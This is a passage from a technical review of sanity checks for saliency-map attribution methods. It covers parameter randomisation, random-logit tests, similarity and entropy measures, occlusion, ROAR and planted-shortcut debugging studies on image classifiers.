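where φ is the trained lower part, g is the upper part, and θ_R stands for the weights that the test randomises. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no information about that pixel reaches g. The output can't depend on the pixel, whether g is trained or random, and a faithful map should give it a score of zero both times.

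Integrated Gradients behaves this way because its scores contain the gradient as a factor. LRP behaves the same way because it passes relevance mostly along connections with non-zero weights. The Shapley value does as well, because by definition it assigns zero to any input that never affects the output.

Pixels that score zero in both maps can raise SSIM considerably. In a window where both maps are zero, both factors of the formula equal 1, so the window's SSIM is 1. If φ ignores 40% of the image and scaling leaves zero at zero, the average SSIM will be about 0.40 even if the maps have nothing in common elsewhere. A noisy method that puts random scores in the ignored region would get a lower SSIM and appear to depend more on the weights, although its map is less faithful.

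Binder and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomised everything above it with five seeds, and made LRP maps of three photographs, labelled "tench", "golf ball" and "church". The outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers and the flagstick stood out both before and after randomisation, while the lake, the skin and the grass stayed mostly blank. When they used LRP to explain the activations at layer 12, without a target class, uniform surfaces such as the lake and the grass already received less relevance.

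The logical argument is sound for pixels that have no effect on φ, but a trained network probably responds at least a little to the lake and the grass. A random g could amplify a weak response, so for these pixels the conclusion is expected but not guaranteed. Part of the maps' stability may also come from the backward rule and not from the network's insensitivity to those pixels, and the photographs can't separate the two explanations. The LRP-γ rule in the convolutional layers favours positive contributions, with γ ranging from 1.0 down to 0.01, and rules that do this strongly tend to converge. Repeating the experiment with a method that doesn't converge, such as signed Integrated Gradients, would be a better test.

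A similar argument applies to the random-logit test, although this too is an inference. All logits share every layer except the last, so any pixel that doesn't affect the output of the shared layers should get a score of zero for every class. This may help explain why even the methods that passed had an SSIM of 0.4 or more.

### Large activations survive random weights

Pixels that matter a great deal to the lower layers also tend to keep their prominence. Suppose some of a layer's activations are large and others small, with every large one at least K times every small one, and draw new weights for the neuron above from a normal distribution with mean zero. According to Theorem 2 of Binder and colleagues, the small activations are unlikely to outweigh the large ones. If the large ones make a positive contribution in total, the chance that the small ones match or exceed it is at most

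1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(K × √(n_L / n_S))

where n_L and n_S are the numbers of large and small activations.

With K = 5 and equal numbers of small and large activations, this probability is about 6%. It rises to 17% if there are nine times as many small activations as large ones. These figures include only cases in which the small activations also contribute positively. If we ignore signs and compare only the sizes of the two totals, the probabilities double, to about 13% and 34%.

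Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities for three trained networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They compared the top 5% to 15% of activations in each layer with the bottom 10% to 50%, and averaged the results over 1,000 images. The probabilities were mostly low. In some layers of ResNet-50, they were almost zero because many of the lower activations were close to zero.

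To link activations to maps, they prove a property of gradient times input, Shapley values and LRP αβ. If two inputs feed the same neuron and nothing else, and both contribute positively, the input with the larger contribution gets a score at least as large in absolute value. Regions with large activations should therefore dominate the map with high probability, whatever the random weights.

The plain gradient is not on their list. The derivative of a neuron's output with respect to an input is the weight, which doesn't grow with the activation. A gradient map can therefore change more than a gradient-times-input map for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

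The theorem covers a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues extend it to whole networks by noting that the VGG-16 maps look as it would predict. It also has little bearing on signs. A large activation multiplied by a random weight is as likely to count against the class as for it, so the map should keep highlighting the same places but with different signs, as gradient times input did in the 2018 study. Binder and colleagues say the mismatch is strongest with absolute scores. The argument is therefore a weaker defence of a method whose signed map also stays the same.

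### Skip connections

In some networks, randomising a layer barely changes the output. In a ResNet, for example, the activations that bypass the randomised layer through a skip connection stay the same.

Binder and colleagues tested this on ResNet-34 by randomising one convolutional layer at a time and leaving everything else trained, including the final classifier. They plotted all 1,000 logits before and after randomisation for three images and found a clear correlation. The network's output was largely preserved, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

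They then looked at LRP maps for a convolution near the end of the network and separated the relevance that passed through the shortcut from the relevance that passed through the weights. The weighted part changed a lot but was the weaker of the two. The shortcut part stayed almost the same, and so did the map as a whole.

They also approximate the layers above the shortcut by a linear function, which splits the output into

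A(x, θ_R) + B(x)

where only A depends on the random weights. If an attribution method is linear, its map is a map for A plus a map for B, and the map for B can't change. Suppose that B's map has four times the variance of A's and that the two are uncorrelated. If randomisation replaces A's map with an unrelated one of the same variance, the correlation between the complete maps will still be 4/5, or 0.8. A method could lower this figure by adding noise or by leaving out B, and either would make the map worse.

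This is a good argument against reading too much into the randomisation of a single layer. It is weaker for a top-down cascade, which randomises the final classifier first. The layers above the shortcut are then no longer fixed, so B(x) changes too, and there is no reason to expect the new logits to resemble the old ones. When Hedström and colleagues ran cascades on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as one layer was randomised. VGG-16 also has no skip connections, so they can't explain its stable maps.

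### What remains when every layer is random

Randomising all the layers weakens all three reasons for a faithful map to stay the same, but noise still lowers the score.

The trained lower part φ no longer exists, so the map can't reflect which pixels φ had learned to ignore or which regions its activations had emphasised. Some of this effect may remain at the input, with bright pixels still tending to outweigh dark ones, because Theorem 2 also covers pixels that feed a random first layer, provided their values aren't negative. Skip connections remain, but they now run between random layers and no longer carry learned features.

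Binder and colleagues suggest that a bottom-up cascade could work better, since it destroys the large trained activations first. Hedström and colleagues compared both directions on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The bottom-up cascade lowered the SSIM for every method and shrank the differences between methods. The maps from the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation, which had hardly changed under the top-down cascade, changed visibly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

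These results don't show that the methods that failed top-down randomisation are faithful. The rank-1 theorem also predicts that the z+ map will change when the early layers change, and randomising from the bottom up can hardly test the influence of the last layers.

Another option, besides changing the order, is to exclude what should stay the same. Binder and colleagues propose explaining the activations of an intermediate layer first, then measuring change only at pixels that affect those activations. For networks with skip connections, they propose leaving out the relevance that passes through those connections. They acknowledge that these changes depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer work the same way for every network.

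One recommendation is to use the similarity score only as a binary test of whether randomisation changes the map. Hedström and colleagues report that the maps from every method they examined change to some degree, so every method passes. That standard is very low if randomising any layer can produce the change. Applying the same test to the last layer alone is more useful, and several modified backpropagation methods still do badly on it. Trained lower layers can explain some shared structure between the maps for two classes, but they don't require those maps to match to within a fraction of a percent.

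### A different task can reverse the result

A map may also stay the same because the dataset's images contain only one thing to highlight. An MNIST image is just a digit on a black background, so a random network's map may highlight the digit, as the correct map does. The two maps are then similar even if the attribution method works properly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and suspect that ImageNet has a milder form of the problem because its photographs usually show one centred object.

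They describe the problem in the language of causal inference. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses, and each of these affects the map. The task is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the network on the map. To correct for it, they compare the maps for several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

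Here S is the saliency map, M_t is a network trained on task *t*, and M′ is a random network. The last term is the probability that image x comes from task *t*. If only the standard task is possible, the expression becomes the original test.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of its input. They compared plain gradient maps with Guided Backpropagation maps because the original test had separated the two methods so clearly.

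In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the missing half. On complete digits, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In another task, some images contained a rectangle or an empty circle as well as the digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. For the same image, each network's map highlighted the object it needed for its own task.

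They also paired small ImageNet pictures, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. Their positions were random, and the correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. A ResNet-18 trained further on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the example shown, with an espresso and a baboon, its Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from a network without the extra training highlighted both pictures.

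Guided Backpropagation therefore passes on these tasks, as does the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer either method, and that passing may be too weak a requirement to separate methods. They present only example maps, without similarity scores, but they knew in advance which object should matter, so they could check the maps against a better standard than a viewer's expectations.

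The result fits the theory of image recovery, since a network that has learned to ignore baboons should leave the baboon out of its partial copy of the image. It shows that the map depends on training, as Nie and colleagues had found when they mixed trained and random layers.

These comparisons don't show that the map depends on the class, because the maps came from differently trained networks or from a random one, never from two logits of the same network. A random-logit test on the pairs would compare the maps for "espresso" and "banana" in the same trained network. If the theory is right, Guided Backpropagation would highlight the espresso both times. A network with separate logits for "espresso" and "baboon" would make a clearer test, because the correct maps would lie on different halves of the image.

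### Averaging out the noise

Hedström and three colleagues tried to keep the parameter-randomisation test while reducing the influence of noise. Two of them, Weber and Lapuschkin, had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

Their smoothed test makes N copies of the image with a little random noise added to each, computes a map for every copy, and averages the maps. It does this for the trained network and for the randomised one, then compares the two averages:

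q_l = ρ(average of e_i, average of ê_(l,i))

Here *i* runs over the N copies, and the other symbols are as before. They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies. The results changed a lot up to 50 copies and little after that, so they recommend 50. They ran the cascade from the bottom up.

In tests of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet images, averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based maps considerably, as the noise theorem predicts, but barely changed it for the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap between any two methods during the cascade fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

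Hedström and colleagues present this as support for the theorem, and the gap did shrink as the theorem predicts, but only by about a tenth. Either noise accounts for less of the difference between methods than the theorem might suggest, or much of the noise remains after averaging over 50 copies. The theorem shows how noise can affect the score, but it doesn't establish the size of that effect in a given network.

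The smoothed test needs at least 50 times as many maps, and its user must choose the number of copies and the amount of noise. SmoothGrad already averages over noisy copies, so the test partly turns the plain gradient into SmoothGrad and makes the two methods harder to tell apart. Hedström and colleagues also admit that noise may be a real property of a method. A practitioner who looks at a single gradient map sees that noise, so a test that removes it assesses a cleaner map than the one in use.

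### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

Their other revision gives up similarity scores altogether. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e and ê are again the maps before and after randomisation, and ξ is the entropy of a map's histogram. To compute it, they sort the pixel scores into B bins, usually 100, and calculate

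ξ = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of pixels in bin *i*. Entropy is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and highest if they spread evenly over all of them.

In a four-bin histogram, a trained network's map with 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.94. If randomisation spreads the pixels evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39, and q is about 0.47. A positive q counts as a good result, on the reasoning that a random network is less certain of its output, so a faithful map should carry less information and look more disordered.

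Unlike SSIM, this score does not reward pure noise, because a random map is equally complex before and after parameter randomisation and so scores close to 0. It also needs only two maps per image and no separate scaling step.

Hedström and colleagues applied the revised test to ten methods and a baseline of random attributions, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and the small LeNet network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method came first on every task. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. The random baseline ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins. No method's map became as disordered as pure noise, even when the whole network was randomised.

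When established methods rank below random numbers, the measure may be at fault. A histogram ignores where the scores are in the image. If a map moved from the cat to the lawn but kept the same distribution of scores, q would be 0 and the method would seem not to have reacted. Conversely, a map could keep every pixel in the same order and still do well on the test if randomisation spread the values out.

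The assumption that a random network should give a more complex map can also be wrong. Gupta and Arora's competition between classes leaves an almost blank map when the weights are random, which seems a sensible result for a network that has learned nothing. But a blank map has all its pixels in one bin and so an entropy of 0, which would make q −1, the worst possible value.

Dividing by the original entropy also favours sparse, clean maps over maps that were already noisy. A rise of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5 if the original entropy was 1, but only 0.125 if it was 4. This may be part of the reason Guided Backpropagation overtook the gradient. Hedström and colleagues add that the score can vary with the task and with the size of the objects in the images. They also had to choose the number of bins, and standard statistical rules for doing so gave inconsistent results.

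They compared the three versions of the test by measuring each one's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test gives stable scores and rankings when the image or the network changes slightly, and different ones when the change is drastic. They used four groups of attribution methods on each of four tasks, for a total of 16 settings.

| Version of the test | Range of reliability scores | Settings in which it scored highest |
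|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.523 to 0.691 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 0.533 to 0.688 | 7 |
| Entropy | 0.548 to 0.740 | 9 |

The case for replacing the original test is modest. The original never ranked first, but many of the differences are small. In one VGG-16 setting, the three versions scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650. Each new version also did worse than the original in four settings. Reliability here means consistency, and a test can be consistent while measuring the wrong thing. Hedström and colleagues advise against judging an explanation by any single metric.

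### When the measure decides the verdict

Two maps can be similar on one measure and unrelated on another, so the choice of measure alone can turn a failure into a pass. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports three measures for SEAMS, a method that marks important pixels with a soft mask. SEAMS masks can resemble edge-detector output, so the paper compares masks from a trained network with masks from a fully random one on 100 ImageNet images. The Pearson correlation was 0.278 and the cosine similarity was 0.357. The intersection over union, which is the area shared by both masks divided by the area covered by either, was 0.042 at a threshold of 0.5.

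The paper describes all three figures as low and relies most on the overlap, but overlap depends on mask size. If two masks each cover a random 8% of the image, their expected overlap is also about 0.04, so the reported figure may be no lower than chance. The correlation of 0.278 suggests that the photograph still has some effect on both masks.

The disagreement is much sharper in Angelakis's audit in *qZACH-ViT* (2026). The network is a very small vision transformer with about 250,000 parameters. It divides each image into 196 patches, and each map gives one score per patch. Angelakis trained it on seven sets of medical images, with only 50 training images per class, then randomised all its parameters and compared the maps on 28 images, four from each set.

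Attention Rollout follows the transformer's attention weights from layer to layer, and a variant also uses gradients. RISE, a black-box method, covers random parts of the image and gives high scores to patches that tend to be visible when the class score is high. The network also produces its own patch scores, which add up to its logits.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% | JS divergence |
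|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own patch scores | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

The overlap column shows the fraction of the highest-scoring tenth of patches that stayed the same. Unrelated rankings would give about 0.10. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence treats each map as a probability distribution and is 0 if the two are identical, so a high value means a large change.

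RISE fails about as badly as a method can when measured by cosine similarity, because its maps before and after are almost parallel. But its rank correlation shows that the new order of the patches is unrelated to the original order. RISE also changed more than any other method when measured by overlap, and its most important patches before and after coincide no more often than chance.

Cosine similarity is misleading here because the maps are positive and nearly flat. Suppose every patch scores about 1, with independent random variation of about 3% in each map. The constant part dominates the dot product, and the cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 0.03²), or about 0.999. The ranking depends only on the small variation, so the rank correlation is about 0. JS divergence has the same problem, since two nearly uniform distributions are always close. Subtracting the mean from each map before computing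 the cosine would remove the constant part.

Angelakis draws the same lesson about cosine similarity, but also describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all four measures. The table supports that description only for cosine similarity and JS divergence. On overlap, Integrated Gradients changed less than every other method except Attention Rollout. Its rank correlation was 0.086, while three other methods had correlations below zero.

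With 28 images, small differences in the table mean little. The network had also learned some tasks poorly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only about 0.27 on retinal scans with four classes, so there may have been little learning for randomisation to destroy on those images. The gap between RISE's 0.999 and −0.076 is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but even the lower figure doesn't prove that RISE depends on the weights. RISE used only 128 random masks to score 196 patches, so its maps contain sampling noise, which lowers rank correlation. Comparing two RISE maps of the same trained network made with different masks would show how much of the reordering comes from the masks alone.

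## What does a pass or a failure say about faithfulness?

Under LRP α1β0 and several related methods, the maps for two unrelated classes match almost exactly. Sixt and colleagues argue that such methods cannot explain a network's predictions faithfully. Their argument has two premises:

1. The last layer decides which class the network predicts.
2. The map does not depend on the last layer.

They conclude that the map cannot faithfully explain the prediction.

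### Does the argument hold?

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog. The layer below the output has two features, with a value of 4 for the cat's ears and 3 for the dog's snout. The "cat" logit gives them weights of 1 and −1, and the "dog" logit gives them −1 and 1. The logits are then 1 and −1, so the network predicts "cat". If we swap the two sets of weights, it predicts "dog", although nothing below the output has changed. A map that ignores the last layer also stays the same, so it can't explain why the network made one prediction rather than the other.

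The lower layers also affect the prediction, though. The last layer's weights are the same for every photograph, so when the network labels one picture "cat" and another "dog", the difference comes from the features that the lower layers compute. A map that depends only on the lower layers might help explain that difference, but it can't help explain why the network scored "cat" above "dog" for a single photograph.

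The second premise can hold to different degrees. Sixt and colleagues present complete convergence as the worst case, and LRP α1β0 on VGG-16 comes close enough to it that the premise is true for practical purposes. Composite LRP on the same network keeps some coarse class information, so only a weaker conclusion follows for that method.

The argument also assumes that a faithful method would give different maps for different logits, which isn't always true. If a network only separates healthy from diseased scans, the same pixels may count for one class and against the other, and the two correct maps would look identical without their signs. This is a weak explanation for a failure on ImageNet, because the relative importance of every pixel would have to be the same for "Persian cat", "King Charles Spaniel" and "teapot".

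So the argument works for methods whose maps barely change, as long as "explaining the prediction" means explaining the choice between classes.

### Which claims does a failure refute?

Some people claim that a saliency map shows why the network chose one class and not another. A clear failure on the random-logit test refutes this claim, and so does a map that stays the same when only the last layer is randomised.

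A more modest claim is that the map shows which parts of the image reach the classifier. The random-logit test can't refute this, because all the logits receive the same features. The cascading test can provide evidence against it, depending on how many layers are randomised before the map changes. If the map stays the same only while randomisation is limited to the last layer, it may still reflect everything the classifier receives. But some maps stayed nearly constant even after randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Such a map mostly reflects what the early layers respond to, and may highlight a feature that later layers discard.

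Someone may also claim only that the map finds the object. Neither test checks this, since an edge detector fails both and can still outline a bird. Finding the object isn't evidence of faithfulness, because the network may rely on something else in the picture. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, even a map that always favours the centre can score well against human annotations.

### What a pass leaves open

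A saliency method must respond to the last layer to explain a choice between classes, but it can do so and still produce unfaithful maps. If a software bug made the method return the map for the next class in the list, a request for "cat" might return the map for "dog". Both tests measure only whether a map changes, so the method would get about the same scores with the bug as without it, even though every map would explain the wrong class.

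To find out whether the highlighted pixels matter, researchers have to change the pixels or build a network whose reasons they already know.

### Occlusion favours some methods that fail

Binder and colleagues began their critique with a conflict between two kinds of evidence. They ran an occlusion test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, replacing regions of a photograph one by one with the same regions from a blurred copy, in an order set by the saliency map. Blurring keeps the altered picture closer to a real photograph than a black square would. The researchers tracked the softmax score during the replacement, which should fall quickly if the map highlights what the network uses.

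Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the occlusion test. Binder and colleagues found the conflict with the top-down cascade surprising because they see the tests as parallel, with the cascade gradually randomising the model and occlusion gradually corrupting the data. They also argue that occlusion is closer to practice because it examines the trained network people will use, rather than a randomised one nobody would deploy.

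Occlusion probably can't detect a method that ignores the class on photographs with one object. This is an inference from how the test works, not a result that Binder and colleagues report. If a method highlights the cat for both "cat" and "teapot", covering the highlighted regions still removes the cat, and the "cat" score falls. The test uses only one of the two maps, so it can't show that they are identical.

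A photograph with two objects could reveal that a map highlights the wrong one. Suppose the "cat" logit is 5 and the "dog" logit is 4, and ignore all other classes. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.73. If covering an animal reduces its logit to 1, then covering the cat lowers this probability to 0.05, while covering the dog raises it to 0.98. A map that highlights the dog first would therefore do badly at explaining the "cat" prediction. A photograph with only a cat would not reveal this error, because it has no dog to cover.

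A direct check would be to run the occlusion test on the usual photographs, using the map for a random logit instead of the correct logit. If the "cat" score fell just as fast, the test would not depend on class information.

The result still supports the weaker claim that these maps find regions the network's prediction depends on. Guided Backpropagation and LRP may do better than gradient methods because their maps are less noisy and so rank whole regions more reliably. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is also an imperfect criterion. It produces partly implausible images, and a different way of covering the regions would give different scores.

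### Retraining favours neither group

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the ROAR ("remove and retrain") test to rule out score drops that occur only because the damaged images are unlike the training images.

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image in the dataset.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value.
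3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test images.
5. Compare the result with that of a network trained after random pixels were removed.

A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random one. In the benchmark's experiments, accuracy fell far less with retraining than without it, so much of the usual drop comes from the unfamiliar images.

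Sixt and colleagues read the 2018 results as showing that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did about equally badly, and that both did worse than random removal. Only one of these methods converges, so they conclude that ROAR doesn't separate methods that converge from those that don't.

Later experiments on the small images of CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy held steady for both methods until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a good result for Grad-CAM and a poor one for Integrated Gradients, even though Integrated Gradients satisfies several mathematical axioms. That comparison took 120 rounds of training, for eight methods at five levels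 of removal with three repeats, which is why the researchers didn't attempt it on ImageNet.

Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its smooth maps. The 2021 paper tested this by smoothing the maps of another method, InputIBA, whose ROAR result then rose to about the level of Grad-CAM's. ROAR removes whole regions when a map is smooth, but when a map is speckled it removes scattered pixels, which a network can partly reconstruct from their neighbours. Smoothness can therefore improve a method's ROAR result even though it has little to do with class sensitivity.

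*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. This might explain how a method can do worse than random. If the pixels removed using Guided Backpropagation lie along a bird's outline, the gaps still show the bird's shape, which random gaps would not. This explanation is plausible, but it needs a test in which the network is given only the positions of the gaps.

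ROAR also does not measure faithfulness to a given network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that each score comes from a series of new networks, so it shows whether a method finds the features that matter in the dataset. The original network may have relied on different features. Dembinsky and colleagues add that retraining can change a model in uncontrolled ways, and that removing a feature may have no effect if another carries the same information.

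*GANMEX* uses a version of ROAR better suited to comparing classes. It divides the classes into pairs, removes the pixels that favour one member of a pair over the other, and trains a classifier to separate the two. For zebras and horses, removing the stripes should reduce the classifier's accuracy more than removing the legs. A map that doesn't depend on the class is not especially likely to rank the stripes first.

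Occlusion and ROAR give conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation, but both are consistent with the finding that its maps hardly depend on the class, because a method can highlight regions the network relies on without showing which class they support.

### A planted background

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a network a fault on purpose and checking whether saliency maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then labelled 97% of empty backgrounds with the matching animal, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

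They used SSIM to score the maps against two masks. The plain mask gives all the relevance to the background and none to the animal. The weighted mask also accounts for the map that the same method produces for the background alone. The table gives average scores over 190 images, alongside the methods' results on the two sanity checks.

| Method | Sanity checks | Plain mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|---|
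| Gradient | Passes | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on signs | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LRP-ε | Does not converge | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fails | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Deconvnet | Fails | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| PatternAttribution | Fails | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The methods that fail the sanity checks found the background almost as well as the others, at least as measured by the weighted mask. This makes sense because sky and bamboo differ in colour and texture, which early layers can detect. Each image also contains only one of the two backgrounds, so a map doesn't have to separate evidence for "bird" from evidence for "dog".

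However, the weighted mask is lenient. An edge detector should also score well, because it would highlight much the same bamboo with or without a dog in front of it. The plain mask is too strict, since it requires relevance to cover the whole background evenly. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, scored 0.98 with the weighted mask and only 0.075 with the plain one.

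The study also tested networks trained with 10% of the labels wrong. The map for a mislabelled image looked similar to the map from a network trained with the correct label. SSIM between the two ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods, so passing the sanity checks did not make a method useful for finding labelling errors. The third fault was weights reset by a software bug. This is effectively the parameter-randomisation test, and the results agreed with those of Sixt and colleagues.

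The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw predictions with maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. A sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 respectively, and the model that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background model highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because of its predictions.

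### Cues that nobody expects

The birds-and-dogs experiment doesn't show whether someone would notice a shortcut without knowing what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, the tag "MGH" appeared on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

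They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images to the planted class, and as normal if every cue moved fewer than 10%. This confirmed what each network relied on before anyone looked at a map.

The study compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. When the researchers knew about the cue and used images that contained it, the maps revealed the tag and the stripes. The maps were less reliable for the blur, which has no sharp shape to highlight. When the images did not contain the cue, maps from faulty and normal networks were too similar to reveal the fault conclusively.

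The methods also gave false alarms, with maps that appeared to show dependence on the cue in networks that did not use it. This is a serious weakness for debugging. A tag has sharp, bright edges, so a method that partly copies the image will highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it. Methods that pass the sanity checks can also give false alarms, for instance if they multiply by the input.

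The accompanying user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. SmoothGrad was the only saliency method tested. Without a warning about possible cues, participants could not reliably detect the fault with any of the explanations. When participants were warned, the researchers found evidence that they could detect it only for visible cues, and only with a method that measures the influence of concepts chosen by the user, such as "stripes".

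*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. But even if the explanations of faulty and normal networks differ measurably, users may not be able to use the difference, because they rarely have a clean copy of the suspect network for comparison.

Methods outside the converging group also differ in how well they find shortcuts. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a similar shortcut and found that a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients did better than the ordinary version. Knowing that a method passes the sanity checks is therefore not enough to decide which one to use for finding shortcuts.

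None of these experiments tested whether a map could separate two cues in the same image. A harder test would train a network to treat one tag as evidence for "child" and another as evidence for "adult", then show it an X-ray with both. A useful map for "child" should give the two tags opposite signs. A converging method would probably highlight the same tags for both classes, even if it had done well on the background test.

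### When low-level evidence is enough

Sixt and colleagues concede that a map's independence from the later layers may not matter much in some applications. Their example is a study that used LRP α1β0 on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. They argue that local, low-level features predict the disease, and that the scans lack conflicting evidence because the disease affects the whole brain. A map of features from the early layers may therefore be enough.

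This is a reasonable defence if the user wants to see where possible signs of disease are. It does not justify using the map to check the classifier, because the map could look exactly the same if the last layer had learned to treat healthy tissue as a sign of disease. The defence is also weaker if the network must distinguish Alzheimer's from another form of dementia, because a scan could then contain evidence for both. Sixt and colleagues offered the example as a possibility and did not test it on brain scans.

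A failing method is most misleading when someone is trying to understand a mistake. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat as "fox". A map for "fox" that highlights the ears suggests that the network mistook the cat's ears for a fox's, but the map doesn't support that explanation if the map for "cat" highlights the ears in the same way. A user should at least compare the maps for the two classes before concluding that the ears caused the mistake.

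### The tests in recent work

Recent surveys treat the sanity checks as a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey recommend running them for any image attribution method, and say that a failure means the heatmap doesn't depend on what the model has learned. That claim is too strong for a method that ignores only the later layers, such as Guided Backpropagation, whose maps do change with training. Their table lists LRP-ε as passing but has no row for LRP α1β0, so a reader could wrongly assume that LRP passes in general.

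Dembinsky and colleagues advise practitioners to combine several measures and compare the results with random or naive baselines. They suggest that practitioners who are unsure what to measure prioritise fidelity, their term for how well an explanation matches the model.

A recent weather-forecasting study shows how this can work in practice. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, built a tool for inspecting models that forecast the weather on a network of connected points. It uses Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to show which earlier conditions influenced a forecast. To check the maps, they randomised all the model's weights five times and made four comparisons:

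| Comparison | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Trained model's map with random models' maps | Whether the map depends on training |
| Random models' maps with one another | How much similarity to expect without any training |
| Trained model's map with the input | Whether the map copies the input |
| Random models' maps with the input | Whether untrained models' maps copy it too |

Comparing random models' maps with one another supplies the baseline that the original test lacked. For forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the random models' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's maps. The spatial patterns had almost no correlation with the input, but the ranking of weather variables had some, with large-valued variables tending to rank higher.

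Lucatelli and colleagues therefore added deletion tests, in which they set inputs to their average values in the order given by the map, in random order, or in order of size. Deleting the inputs that Integrated Gradients ranked highest changed the forecast more than either alternative, so the ranking reflected more than input size. The results held for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 with especially large errors. Gradient times input also did well.

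These checks address two of the main gaps in a simple pass, but they have limits. Randomising all the weights at once can't show whether a method ignores the last layers. The random-logit test doesn't apply directly because the model predicts quantities such as temperature and rainfall instead of classes. The nearest equivalent is to compare explanations of two different outputs of the same model. In the hurricane example, the map for temperature was concentrated around the target location and mainly highlighted the temperature six hours earlier, while the explanation for rainfall was spread over many variables.
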